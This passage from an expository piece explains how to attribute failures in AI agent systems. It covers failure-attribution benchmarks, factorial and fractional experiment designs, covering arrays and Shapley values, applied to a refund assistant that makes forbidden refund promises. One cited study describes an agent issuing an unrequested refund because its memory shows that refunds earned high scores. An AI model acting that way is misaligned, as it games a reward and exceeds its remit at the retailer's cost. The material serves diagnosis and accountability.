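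For joint failures, the earliest-step rule selects, by convention, the first step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose the agent misreads the price at step 3 and a checking agent fails to notice at step 8. Correcting either step would have been enough, so the rule selects step 3. A developer might reasonably prefer to repair the checker, because it could also catch other mistakes.

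Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build the Who&When benchmark, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-designed, general-purpose team of five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed.

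In 2025, the best automated methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Scores have risen a lot since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) named the right step in 52.7% of all 184 failures by first mapping which steps used the results of earlier ones. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods under a common setup. The best of them scored 44.6%, and the paper's own method scored 46.7%.

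Finding the step that caused a failure is still hard in long runs. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) found the right step in 55.2% of the algorithm-generated runs, which average about nine steps, but in only 29.3% of the Magentic-One runs, which average about 52. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found it in 39.3% of Magentic-One runs by simply asking Claude Opus 4.8, though their percentages imply a test set of only 28 runs.

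All these scores measure agreement with people who read the logs. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that Who&When defines a decisive error by the effect of replacing a step, but its annotators never replaced one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried correcting the steps their method identifies and rerunning the task. *DoVer* (2025) does test its guesses by intervening in the run.

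A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its labels from actual interventions. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders insert one error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This tests a single change, made by adding an error rather than fixing one. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) correctly identified the faulty step in 90.9% of these failures, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant.

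Differences in the data explain some of that gap. Duan and colleagues had 6,257 injected failures and 218 natural ones, and the natural runs had about 27 candidate steps each, compared with six in the injected runs. But Who&When Pro also leaves out failures that occur only when two errors combine. Inserting either error alone leaves the run successful, so the builders discard it. The 90.9% is therefore not evidence that the method can diagnose joint failures.

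### Does each failure have one right answer?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking for a single decisive step is a mistake. Three experts independently examined 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the marked steps, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. The paper traces some of the disagreement to different ideas of a good plan. One analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code.

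They also argue that benchmarks with one right answer made language models look worse at this task than they are. When they ran each model three times and ranked steps by how often the model named them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.13. The 0.44 can't be compared with the 14.2% on Who&When because the two figures measure different things.

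The annotations are weaker evidence against a single cause than they appear. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so three experts who agreed on the worst mistake but differed in how many minor ones they listed would produce many steps marked by only one person. No one reran the tasks with the marked steps corrected, and some of the marks may be wrong.

Whether correcting a step would have rescued a run is a factual question that reruns can answer, at least as a probability. If correcting either of two steps would have worked, calling one of them *the* cause is a choice about whom to hold responsible or what to repair. In and colleagues are right that a benchmark shouldn't mark an answer wrong for naming the other step, but their evidence doesn't show how often runs have two such steps.

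### Single swaps as a first screen

Defenders of single swaps can accept these objections and still recommend trying single swaps first. The investigator restores each component alone and compares the sum of the effects with the total gap between the failing and reference configurations. If they match, she makes the repair. If no restoration works, or the effects add up to more than the gap, she tests combinations. In the meantime, any restoration that did work can protect customers.

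This screen detects the four-way joint failure, because the effects add up to far more than the gap, and the redundant failure, because the effects add up to zero. When there are two separate faults, their effects add up to the gap, so she repairs both and stops.

But it misses the system that fails only when the prompt line is combined with either the note or the page. Restoring the prompt line closes the whole gap, so she deletes the line and leaves two bad documents in place. To catch this, she also has to install each component alone in the working system. Those effects add up to zero rather than the whole gap, so she knows to keep looking.

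With *k* components, swapping in both directions takes 2*k* + 2 configurations, including the failing and reference ones. For ten components, that is only 22 of the 1,024 possible combinations. For four it is 10 of 16, and for three it is all eight.

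## Testing components in combination with factorial designs

Fisher (1926) objected to Russell's advice in the same year. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, he called the one-question rule "wholly mistaken" and warned that nature, faced with a single question, "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed". He recommended large experiments that vary several things at once according to a plan, which statisticians call a factorial design. For an AI system, a factorial design means testing combinations of component states, so that the investigator can estimate interactions as well as separate effects.

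Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, argued for factorial designs with an imaginary dispute between two researchers. One tests fertilisers on the variety of a new crop that he thinks is best. Three years later, a colleague who has been testing varieties reports that a different one is better. The fertiliser results now apply to a variety nobody will grow, and the varieties were compared at a fertiliser level that won't be recommended. If the researchers had grown every variety with every level of fertiliser, they would have known whether the varieties responded differently to fertiliser. A retailer would have the same problem if one team tuned the system prompt on last month's model while another chose a new model using last month's prompt.

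Combining the trials can also save work, because each plot then counts towards more than one comparison. Yates compared three separate fertiliser trials of 18 plots each with one factorial trial on the same 54 plots. Even assuming that the factorial layout doubled the random variance of each plot, he found it 50% more efficient at estimating the average effect of each fertiliser.

Yates also used a real trial, on peas. Over six plots each, the yields were 317.3 pounds with no fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. Yates pointed out that an experimenter who ran two separate trials, testing nitrogen only on plots with potash and potash only on plots with nitrogen, would correctly reject potash. But he would also conclude that nitrogen did almost nothing, which Yates called "a seriously erroneous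 judgment". The interaction wasn't statistically significant, so the trial illustrates the mistake better than it shows how peas respond to fertiliser.

### Computing the effects

To apply this to the refund assistant, give each component a number *x* that is −1 when the component is old and +1 when it is new. For two components, the failure rate *y* is

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂

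The last term is the interaction. With four components, the model has an average, four single terms, six terms for pairs, four for triples and one for all four together:

*y* = *b*₀ + Σ*b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ*b*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + Σ*b*ᵢⱼₖ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ₖ + *b*₁₂₃₄*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄

That makes 16 coefficients, one for each of the 16 configurations, so the model can reproduce any set of failure rates exactly.

Each effect is a contrast, which here means the average of eight failure rates minus the average of the other eight. The main effect of the new model is the average rate of the eight configurations with the new model minus the average of the eight with the old one. To find the interaction between the model and the prompt line, the investigator multiplies their two *x* values in each configuration, then subtracts the average rate where the product is −1 from the average where it is +1. Three-way and four-way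 interactions work the same way, with three or four *x* values to multiply. The coefficient *b* is half the effect, because moving from −1 to +1 is a step of two.

For two components, this interaction is half the difference of differences used earlier. Yates introduced the factor of one half so that estimates of main effects and interactions would be equally precise.

### The refund case in all 16 configurations

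The table gives the failure rates for the refund assistant. The daggers mark configurations with an even number of new components, which matter later.

| | Neither document | Memory note only | Outdated page only | Both documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no prompt line | 1% † | 1% | 1% | 1% † |
| Old model, prompt line | 1% | 1% † | 1% † | 1% |
| New model, no prompt line | 1% | 1% † | 1% † | 1% |
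| New model, prompt line | 1% † | 1% | 1% | 40% † |

Seven of the eight configurations with the new model fail 1% of the time and one fails 40% of the time, for an average of 47 ÷ 8 = 5.875%. The eight with the old model average 1%, so the main effect of the new model is 4.875 percentage points. The prompt line, the note and the page each have the same main effect, because the configuration that fails 40% of the time contains all four components.

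Every interaction is also 4.875 points. In the failing configuration all four *x* values are +1, so any product of them is +1. The 40% therefore always goes into the average for the +1 configurations, from which the investigator subtracts the average for the −1 configurations, and the other 15 rates are all 1%. Fifteen effects of exactly the same size indicate a failure confined to one configuration, and when all 15 are positive, that configuration is the one with everything new.

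All 15 equal effects arise because the rate rises only when all four new components are present. Each effect averages that one increase in a different way, so they are not 15 separate influences. If old components are coded as 0 instead of −1, the same rates fit a much shorter equation, *y* = 1 + 39*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄.

Main effects alone can't identify this kind of failure. Suppose instead that any one of the four new components was enough to raise the rate to 40%. Only the configuration with all four old components would stay at 1%, but each main effect would still be 4.875 points. The signs of the interactions distinguish the two cases.

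| What produces the rise from 1% to 40% | Each main effect | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | +4.875 | +4.875 | +4.875 | +4.875 |
| Any one of the four | +4.875 | −4.875 | +4.875 | −4.875 |
| Four separate faults, 9.75 points each | +9.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A factorial design is most useful in the case where single swaps failed in both directions, because the refund promise occurs only when the prompt line is combined with the note, the page, or both. The three components give eight configurations. The prompt line has a main effect of 29.25 points, and the note and the page have 9.75 each, so the two bad documents no longer look harmless. The prompt line's interaction with each document is +9.75, because the line has an effect only when at least one of them is present. The interaction between the two documents is −9.75, because either can replace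 the other.

An average can still mislead when a component helps in one setting and harms in another. The instruction to quote the policy page lowered forbidden promises by 4 points with the current page and raised them by 15 with the outdated one. Its main effect, the average of the two, is +5.5 points, which describes neither situation. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) reports an analysis of 96 configurations of a question-answering system in which two components had no significant effect on their own, but their interaction suggested a joint influence. An investigator should therefore start with the table of rates, which can be read at a glance when there are 16 configurations, and then read the list of effects.

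### Running half the configurations

An investigator can halve the work by testing only the eight configurations marked with a dagger. This is a fractional factorial design. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes the same layout for a chemical product whose stability might depend on temperature and the concentrations of acid, catalyst and monomer. The experimenter runs all eight combinations of three factors and sets the level of the fourth to the product of the other three levels.

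The drawback is aliasing, which means that one estimate contains two effects that the data can't separate. Across these eight configurations, the model's *x* always equals the product of the other three, so the estimate of the model's main effect also includes the three-way interaction among the prompt line, the note and the page. Two-way interactions are aliased in pairs. For example, the interaction between the model and the prompt line can only be estimated as a sum with the interaction between the note and the page.

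In the refund case, the four configurations with the new model, out of eight, average (1 + 1 + 1 + 40) ÷ 4 = 10.75%. The four with the old model average 1%, so the apparent main effect is 9.75 points. This is twice the true effect of 4.875 points because it includes another 4.875 from the three-way interaction. The same happens with the other three components.

The four apparent main effects of 9.75 points add up to exactly 39, so if the investigator looked only at those, she would conclude that she had four separate faults, each responsible for a quarter of the problem. The pairwise estimates show otherwise, because they are also 9.75 points and would be zero if the faults were separate. The raw rates also show this. With separate faults, a system with any two new components would fail 20.5% of the time, but here it fails 1% of the time.

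Aliasing can also make a component that does nothing appear to have an effect. Suppose the new model is irrelevant, and the prompt line, the note and the page together produce the failure. The only configuration in this half that contains all three is the one with everything new, so the eight measured rates are the same as before. The model's estimated main effect is still 9.75 points, but all of it comes from the three-way interaction between the other components.

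Experimenters accept aliasing because they expect most complicated interactions to be small. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this the "sparsity of effects" assumption. Yates similarly assumed that high-order interactions are usually absent or small compared with experimental error. That may be reasonable in crop experiments, but an investigator who suspects a joint failure has a specific reason to doubt it.

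The choice of half also matters, although NIST describes the two halves as equivalent designs and they are equivalent algebraically. The eight unmarked configurations in the table all fail 1% of the time, so an investigator who ran only those would find no main effects or interactions. In that half, each main effect comes out as 4.875 − 4.875 = 0. She should make sure that her half contains the failing configuration. With four components, that half also contains the reference configuration. With three or five, the corresponding rule puts the failing and reference configurations in opposite halves, so she has to run one of them separately.

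Running the other half afterwards removes the ambiguity. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* calls this folding over. The marked half gives the sum of the model's effect and the three-way interaction, 9.75, and the unmarked half gives their difference, 0, so each must be 4.875. But this brings the total back to 16 configurations.

Four more configurations are usually enough. The marked half shows that the failure occurs with all four components new and doesn't occur with any two of them, but it doesn't show whether three are sufficient. The investigator can test this by running the four configurations with exactly three new components, which are the same as restoring each component alone in the failing system. If all four rates are 1%, the failure occurs only when all four components are new. If the rate stays at 40% when she restores the model, the model is irrelevant.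 Single swaps are therefore a natural follow-up to a fractional design, and they bring the total to 12 configurations. The four she leaves out have just one new component, and would matter only if a new component caused the failure by itself and adding any second one prevented it.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used the same half to test four optional aids for a coding agent. The main effects predicted that three of the aids together would do best, but that combination was in the untested half, so the experimenters added it as an extra run. An investigator of a failure should likewise measure any configuration she plans to ship.

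### Covering every pair of states

Before release, nobody has a failing configuration to start from, and a tester may only want to know whether one exists. Software testers use covering arrays for this. A covering array is a set of configurations that includes every combination of states for every pair of components, or for every set of three for more thorough testing. Because its purpose is to trigger a failure, it doesn't need the balance required for comparing averages.

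For four components that can each be old or new, NIST gives an array of five configurations that covers every pair, meaning that any two components appear in all four combinations of old and new. Five is the minimum. With 0 for old and 1 for new, the configurations are 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. Eight configurations are enough to cover every triple, and covering every combination of all four components requires all 16.

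The five-configuration test would miss the refund failure, because its array consists of the reference configuration and the four configurations with exactly one component restored, and all five fail 1% of the time. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives another array that covers every pair. That array includes 1111 and would trigger the failure, but the tester would have picked it by luck. Covering every triple also catches the failure only by luck, because either half of the table above covers every triple in eight configurations, and only the marked half contains the failure.

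Covering arrays stay small as systems grow. *N* configurations can cover every pair of components if the number of components is at most the number of ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ things from *N* − 1. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* credits this result to Kleitman and Spencer and, independently, to Katona. Six configurations are therefore enough for ten components, and eight are enough for thirty-five. A company could test every pair of lines in a thirty-line system prompt, with each line present or absent, using eight versions of the prompt.

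Random failures weaken the guarantee for AI systems. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs six conversations with a configuration that fails 40% of the time and 59 with one that fails 5% of the time. When she sees a failure, she still has to check that it wasn't a background failure, and then find out which of the configuration's states mattered.

### Factorial designs in language-model evaluation

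Evaluators of language models have adopted factorial designs because the same model can score very differently under different test conditions. *Beyond Benchmarks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that choices such as the question format, a request to think step by step and the maximum answer length could change accuracy by up to 70% and even reverse the ranking of models. The paper uses a factorial analysis to estimate the main effects of these choices and the interactions among them. For example, the length limit might interact with the request to think step by step, because a tight limit does little harm to short answers but could cut off a model that reasons step by step before it reaches a conclusion.

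BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, the project's leaderboard, samples configurations of ten such components because earlier work typically varied one at a time. The refund investigator needs something close to this, though she is studying a forbidden promise rather than a wrong answer. She also has to explain what happened in one particular configuration, while a leaderboard can average over many reasonable settings.

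### From single runs to failure rates

The investigator should estimate every configuration's failure rate on the same set of customer requests. Otherwise, she could mistake the effect of harder requests for the effect of a component. She also needs a variety of requests, because running one complaint a hundred times gives a precise failure rate for that complaint but little evidence about others.

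NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, recommends statistical models that separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. In one example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions. On the set about data tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, with larger differences between questions. On the set about formal logic, they answered each question less consistently, and the questions differed less from one another. An investigator who sees the first pattern should add new requests. Repeating existing requests would help her more under the second pattern than under the first.

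Logistic regression is the usual choice when each outcome is either a failure or not. It models the log-odds of failure, the logarithm of the ratio of failures to successes, instead of the failure rate, so it can never predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. Lukassen and colleagues add a term for the difficulty of each input and include pairwise interactions by default. The refund case has only two distinct failure rates, so all 15 effects are still equal on the log-odds scale, at about 0.52.

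Log-odds are hard to estimate when failures are rare. If a configuration's true failure rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 conversations will contain no failures, and the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. This would almost certainly happen in some of the 15 healthy refund configurations, and a logistic model with all 16 terms would then give meaningless coefficients. The investigator can fit fewer terms, use a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, or go back to contrasts of plain percentages.

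She can also test the experiment itself. Lukassen and colleagues added a fake component with two settings, both of which returned the answer unchanged, and found no detectable effect, as expected. They then shuffled the scores at random 500 times, so that no component could have a real effect. They still detected an effect 4.9% of the time, close to the 5% false alarm rate they had set as acceptable. A fake component doubles the number of configurations, but the conversations are still useful because both settings count as repeats of the same real configuration.

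### Expensive changes and missing combinations

Some components are harder to change than others. Editing a prompt takes seconds, and so does switching between two model versions if a provider offers both. But a company that runs models on its own servers may need hours to replace one, and a developer who wants to undo one change to training has to train another model.

Farmers have the same difficulty with operations that don't suit small plots, and Yates described the split-plot design as a solution. In an oat trial, experimenters sowed each large plot with one variety and divided it into four smaller plots with different amounts of nitrogen. The retailer's investigator can likewise deploy the old model, run all eight combinations of the other three components on it, then repeat them on the new model.

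However, anything else that changes between the two deployments will look like an effect of the model. In the oats trial, the random variance for comparisons between varieties was 3.4 times the variance for comparisons between amounts of nitrogen. Comparisons within one deployment avoid this problem. So do interactions with the model, because a disturbance that adds the same amount to every failure rate in a deployment cancels out when she compares differences. To estimate the model's main effect accurately, she should deploy each version several times in random order.

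Other combinations can't run at all. For example, the old model may not accept an input long enough to hold the new prompt, the note and the outdated page together. The investigator then has only 15 rates from which to estimate 16 coefficients. If she fills the gap in the refund case by assuming that the four-way interaction is zero, the missing configuration gets a failure rate of 40%, when the true rate is 1%. Restoring the old model would then appear to make no difference. She would do better to report the gap or find a shorter version of the page that the old model can accept.

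Larger designs can have more gaps if the investigator only needs to estimate pairwise interactions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) varied eight parts of a retrieval system and could still estimate all 28 pairwise interactions from 167 configurations, although it never tested one of the planned settings. The uneven coverage made some estimates less precise.

Substituting a similar configuration for a missing one is also risky. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) compared all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into a form computers can check. For the combination with no tools, it used an earlier result from a model answering in one attempt, on the reasoning that the two are equivalent. If they aren't quite equivalent, every estimated effect will be off. A difference of 8 points in that one configuration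 would shift all three main effects and all four interactions by 2 points each.

### What it costs

The usual objection to factorial designs is that they need too many runs. Suppose each test conversation takes five calls to the assistant's model and one call to a second model that checks the transcript for a forbidden promise. With 100 conversations per configuration and a made-up price of one cent per call, the refund investigation would cost the following:

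| Plan for four components | Configurations | Conversations | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore each component alone | 5 | 500 | 3,000 | $30 |
| Single swaps in both directions | 10 | 1,000 | 6,000 | $60 |
| Half the combinations, then four follow-ups | 12 | 1,200 | 7,200 | $72 |
| All combinations | 16 | 1,600 | 9,600 | $96 |

The objection is weak for four components. The full design costs $66 more than the cheapest plan, which is probably less than the company pays for an hour of an engineer's time. The difference is worth considering for long agent runs, which can cost hundreds of times as much as a short conversation.

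For ten components, testing all 1,024 combinations would take 614,400 calls and cost $6,144. A standard fraction with 32 configurations would take 19,200 calls and cost $192, and pairwise interactions still wouldn't distort its estimates of the main effects. The investigator can also group components, for example by switching all the memory notes together, and test them separately only if the group has an effect. Lukassen and colleagues' software estimates the number of configurations, the time and the cost before it runs anything. It doesn't yet offer fractional designs, though they plan to add them.

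A first screen produces many estimates, and some will look large by chance. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) used its four-factor experiment to generate hypotheses, and drew conclusions only about effects that appeared again at full scale and on held-out models and data. In a failure investigation, the equivalent check is to rerun the failing configuration and the configurations most similar to it with new requests.

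Fisher and Yates also argued that a factorial design gives better estimates for the same effort. Whether it does depends on the failure. Suppose the investigator can run 1,600 conversations. If she restores each component alone, she can run 320 in each of five configurations, while the full factorial design has 100 in each of 16. If the four components are separate faults worth 9.75 points each, both plans measure the same effects, but the estimates from the full design have little more than a quarter of the variance.

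If the failure needs all four components, however, single swaps detect their involvement more easily. Restoring any one component lowers the rate by 39 points, about 14 times the standard error. The full design averages that effect over configurations in which the failure mostly can't occur, so the main effect is 4.875 points, only about six times its standard error. The main effect shrinks as the failure needs more components, from 19.5 points with two to 9.75 with three and about 1.2 with six.

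## Dividing the failure among components with Shapley values

In the refund case, the four main effects add up to 19.5 percentage points, half of the 39 to be explained, and the effects measured by single swaps add up to either 156 or zero. An engineer who only wants to stop the failure doesn't need the effects to add up to 39. But suppose the forbidden refunds have cost the retailer $39,000. One team wrote the prompt line, another runs the memory, a third maintains the policy pages, and an outside supplier provides the model. If the retailer wants the three teams and the supplier to share the cost, it needs a rule for dividing the $39,000 among them.

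Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Why Behind the Action* that accountability requires tracing an agent's actions to their sources even when nobody has reported an error. In their example, a customer asks for an update on a late delivery, and the agent issues a refund because its memory records that earlier refunds earned high scores. Their method shows the model the record of the run one item at a time, in chronological order, and credits each item with the resulting rise in the log-probability of the action. The credits add up to the total rise, but they depend on the order. If the retailer divided its costs this way, installing the four components in the order they shipped, whoever shipped the last one would pay all $39,000.

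In 1951, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for a group of people to divide what they earn together. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the investigator could install the components.

### Computing the shares

*v*(*S*) is the failure rate when the components in the set *S* are in their suspect state and the others are in their reference state. In the refund case, *v* is 40% when *S* contains all four components and 1% for the other fifteen sets, including the empty set, ∅, which is the reference configuration.

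The investigator starts from the reference configuration and installs the suspect components one at a time, crediting each with the change in the failure rate when it goes in. She does this for every possible order, and each component's share is its average credit. Four components can be installed in 24 orders. In every order, the failure rate stays at 1% until the last component goes in, then rises by 39 points. Each component is last in 6 orders, so its share is 39 × 6 ÷ 24 = 9.75 points, or $9,750.

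For *n* components, the share of component *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. In the refund case, the only nonzero term is the one where *S* contains the other three components, and its fraction is 3! × 0! ÷ 4! = 1/4.

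A main effect averages the same differences but gives each of the eight sets an equal weight of 1/8, so it came to 4.875. Game theorists call that average the Banzhaf value. With two components it equals the Shapley value, but with more, the components' Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the total.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- The shares add up to the total effect, which is *v* for the full set minus *v*(∅).
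- Two components that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
- A component that never changes the failure rate gets nothing.
- If the total is the sum of two quantities, such as bad refunds to new customers and bad refunds to returning ones, a component's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

People question the last axiom, additivity, the most. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. But without it, the axioms would allow a rule that splits the total equally among all the components that have any effect. Two separate faults that cause 30 and 9 points of failure would then get 19.5 each, which seems unfair.

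The axioms don't specify what *v* should measure. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that the choice of *v* matters more than the rule for dividing it, because no rule can correct a badly chosen *v*. The components' shares might change if the retailer counted the money it paid out instead of the promises its assistant made.

The rule works well in the case where single swaps failed in both directions. In that case, the promise appears only when the prompt line is present with at least one of the note and the page. The line completes the failure in four of the six orders and each document completes it in one, so the line's share is 26 points and each document's is 6.5.

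### Equal shares from opposite failures

With two components, a component's Shapley value is the average of its effects in the two single swaps. If a failure needs both the note and the page, restoring the note removes 39 points and installing it alone adds none, so its share is 19.5. If either document is enough to cause the failure, restoring the note removes nothing and installing it alone adds 39 points, so its share is again 19.5. The retailer would charge both teams the same amount in both cases, although repairing one document is enough in the first case and both need repair in the second.

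| | Note's share | Page's share | Interaction | Failure rate after fixing only the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure (needs both) | 19.5 | 19.5 | +39 | 1% |
| Redundant failure (either is enough) | 19.5 | 19.5 | −39 | 40% |
| Two separate faults | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20% |

The interaction column restores the distinction. For two components, the interaction is the difference of differences computed from the four failure rates. For more than two, an interaction index averages that quantity over the states of the remaining components. Researchers have proposed several indices with different weights, and *Faith-Shap* (2022) characterises them by axioms that resemble Shapley's. The Shapley interaction index, like the Shapley value, uses weights based on the orders in which components are added. It gives +19.5 for the prompt line with each document and −19.5 for the note with the page, the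 same signs as in the factorial design.

Harsanyi dividends go further and keep all the information in the failure rates. The dividend of a set of components is the part of the failure rate that the set produces jointly and that none of its smaller subsets produces. To find it, she takes *v* for the set and subtracts the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it, starting with *v*(∅). Written out, the dividend of a set *B* is

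*d*(*B*) = Σ (−1)^(|*B*| − |*A*|) *v*(*A*)

where the sum covers every subset *A* of *B*, including the empty set and *B* itself. These are the coefficients of the short equation in the last section, *y* = 1 + 39*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄, with old components coded as 0 and new ones as 1. The refund case therefore has a single dividend of 39 points, which belongs to all four components together, plus the background rate of 1%.

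The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set. When either of two documents is enough, each document has a dividend of 39 and the pair has a dividend of −39, so each document's share is 39 − 19.5 = 19.5. When the prompt line needs one of two documents, the line and each document form a pair with a dividend of 39, and the set of all three has a dividend of −39, so the line's share is 19.5 + 19.5 − 13 = 26.

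### Shapley values in AI agents

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used Shapley values to find out which parts of an agent benefit most from a better model. In their benchmark, CapaBench, an agent has separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection (reviewing failed attempts). All four start with a small model, Llama 3 8B. The team then replaced it with the model being tested in every possible combination of modules, 16 in all, and measured how often the agent succeeded. They tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks.

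On operating-system tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four modules raised the success rate from 1.0% to 60.8%. The Shapley values for this gain were 45.8 points for reasoning, 7.8 for planning, 7.1 for action and −0.8 for reflection. On theorem proving, action accounted for 66.0 points of a 79.8-point gain.

One of their results is closer to the retailer's problem. On ticket ordering, success fell from 19.9% to 1.6% when the larger Llama 3.1 70B ran all four modules. The reasoning module's share of the change was +8.9 points and the shares of two others were close to zero, but the action module's was −27.5, so a developer would know to look at that module first.

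Yang and colleagues also say that modules with high Shapley values consistently perform well when combined. Their results mostly support this. Mixtures of modules chosen by Shapley value beat every model used alone on four of the seven sets of tasks and matched the best one on two. On maths, however, the mixture scored 83.8%, while Qwen 2.5 32B alone scored 86.6%. They had measured each module's Shapley value alongside modules running Llama 3 8B, and that value may change when the other modules run different models.

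*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to logs of runs that have already failed. The method estimates each agent's Shapley value, then multiplies it by the predicted improvement if that agent had performed normally. A separate procedure looks for the faulty step. On the algorithm-generated runs in Who&When, the full method found the right step 36.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% without Shapley values. On the longer runs, it found the right step 18.2% of the time.

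That is weaker support for Shapley values than it looks. The method uses them mainly to identify the responsible agent, and on the algorithm-generated runs it scored 48.5% at this, below the 54.3% GPT-4o scored by reading the whole log. The team also tested on only a tenth of the benchmark, about 18 runs. Because they work from logs, their shares presumably rest on estimates for combinations that never ran.

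Their repair test is more encouraging. They gave GPT-4o their diagnoses of 50 failed runs, had it revise the faulty instructions, and reran the tasks from that point. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, while random changes raised it only to 18.3%. The diagnoses clearly helped, but the test didn't separate the contribution of the Shapley values from that of the rest of the method.

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* divides responsibility among the steps of a single run. Here *v*(*S*) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in *S* keep their actual actions and the agent chooses its actions again at the other steps. Shah simulated a three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Those two steps received shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91.

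When a fresh decision never goes wrong, single-step effects sum to either double the total or zero. They would do a little better in this simulation, where a fresh decision goes wrong 30% of the time and the true total is 0.91 (1 − 0.3²). They would sum to 1.4 or 0.42, depending on how the other step was held, which is still far from the total. But the validation was entirely synthetic, so it shows that the calculation works when the causes are known, not that it finds the causes of real agent failures.

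In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) ran a larger test with planted faults, using simulated payment systems that lose, delay or duplicate messages. Repairing one message at a time identified a true cause in all 126 joint failures and in none of the 70 redundant ones. Shapley values identified a true cause in every failure of both kinds. Sharma's agents followed fixed rules, so each rerun gave an exact answer, which wouldn't happen with a language model.

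Redundancy can cause the same problem in real teams of agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* includes a case where removing agents one at a time gave two of them scores of 0 and 8, while the paper's reference division gave them 3 and 11.

### When there are too many combinations

Computing exact Shapley values requires the failure rate of every configuration. With four components, the full factorial design already tests all 16 configurations, so an investigator who has run it can compute the shares without further tests. If each line of a thirty-line system prompt is treated as a component, there are about a billion configurations, too many to test.

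The usual remedy is to sample. She installs the components in a random order, records each one's contribution, and repeats this with new orders. The contributions in each order add up to the full 39 points, so their averages do too. With thirty components, 200 orders need at most 5,802 configurations. If four of the thirty components jointly cause the failure, each of the four gets 39 points in about a quarter of the orders and nothing in the rest. The standard error of its share is then about 1.2 points, not counting noise from individual conversations. Shah also runs each random order in reverse, so components installed early in one run are installed late in the other. Sharma found that sampled shares came within 1.88% of exact ones.

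Sampling orders gives good estimates of the shares but doesn't directly identify which lines work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for these interactions in inputs of up to about 1,000 words. It masks many different selections of words and records how the model's output changes. For example, the praise in "Her acting never fails to impress" comes from "never" and "fails" together, but methods that score each word separately treat both as positive words.

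The equation behind SPEX is the factorial model with −1 and +1 coding, which Kang and colleagues call a Fourier transform. For a 1,000-word input, it has 2 to the power 1,000 terms, but they found that only a few usually matter. They therefore use aliasing deliberately, with each batch of tests measuring sums of many terms. When large terms are rare, most sums contain at most one large term. They then repeat the batch with certain words switched between masked and unmasked, which flips the sign of the large term in a pattern that depends on which words it involves. An error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels, converts the pattern into the list of words. If many terms were large, several would fall in the same sum and the decoding would fail.

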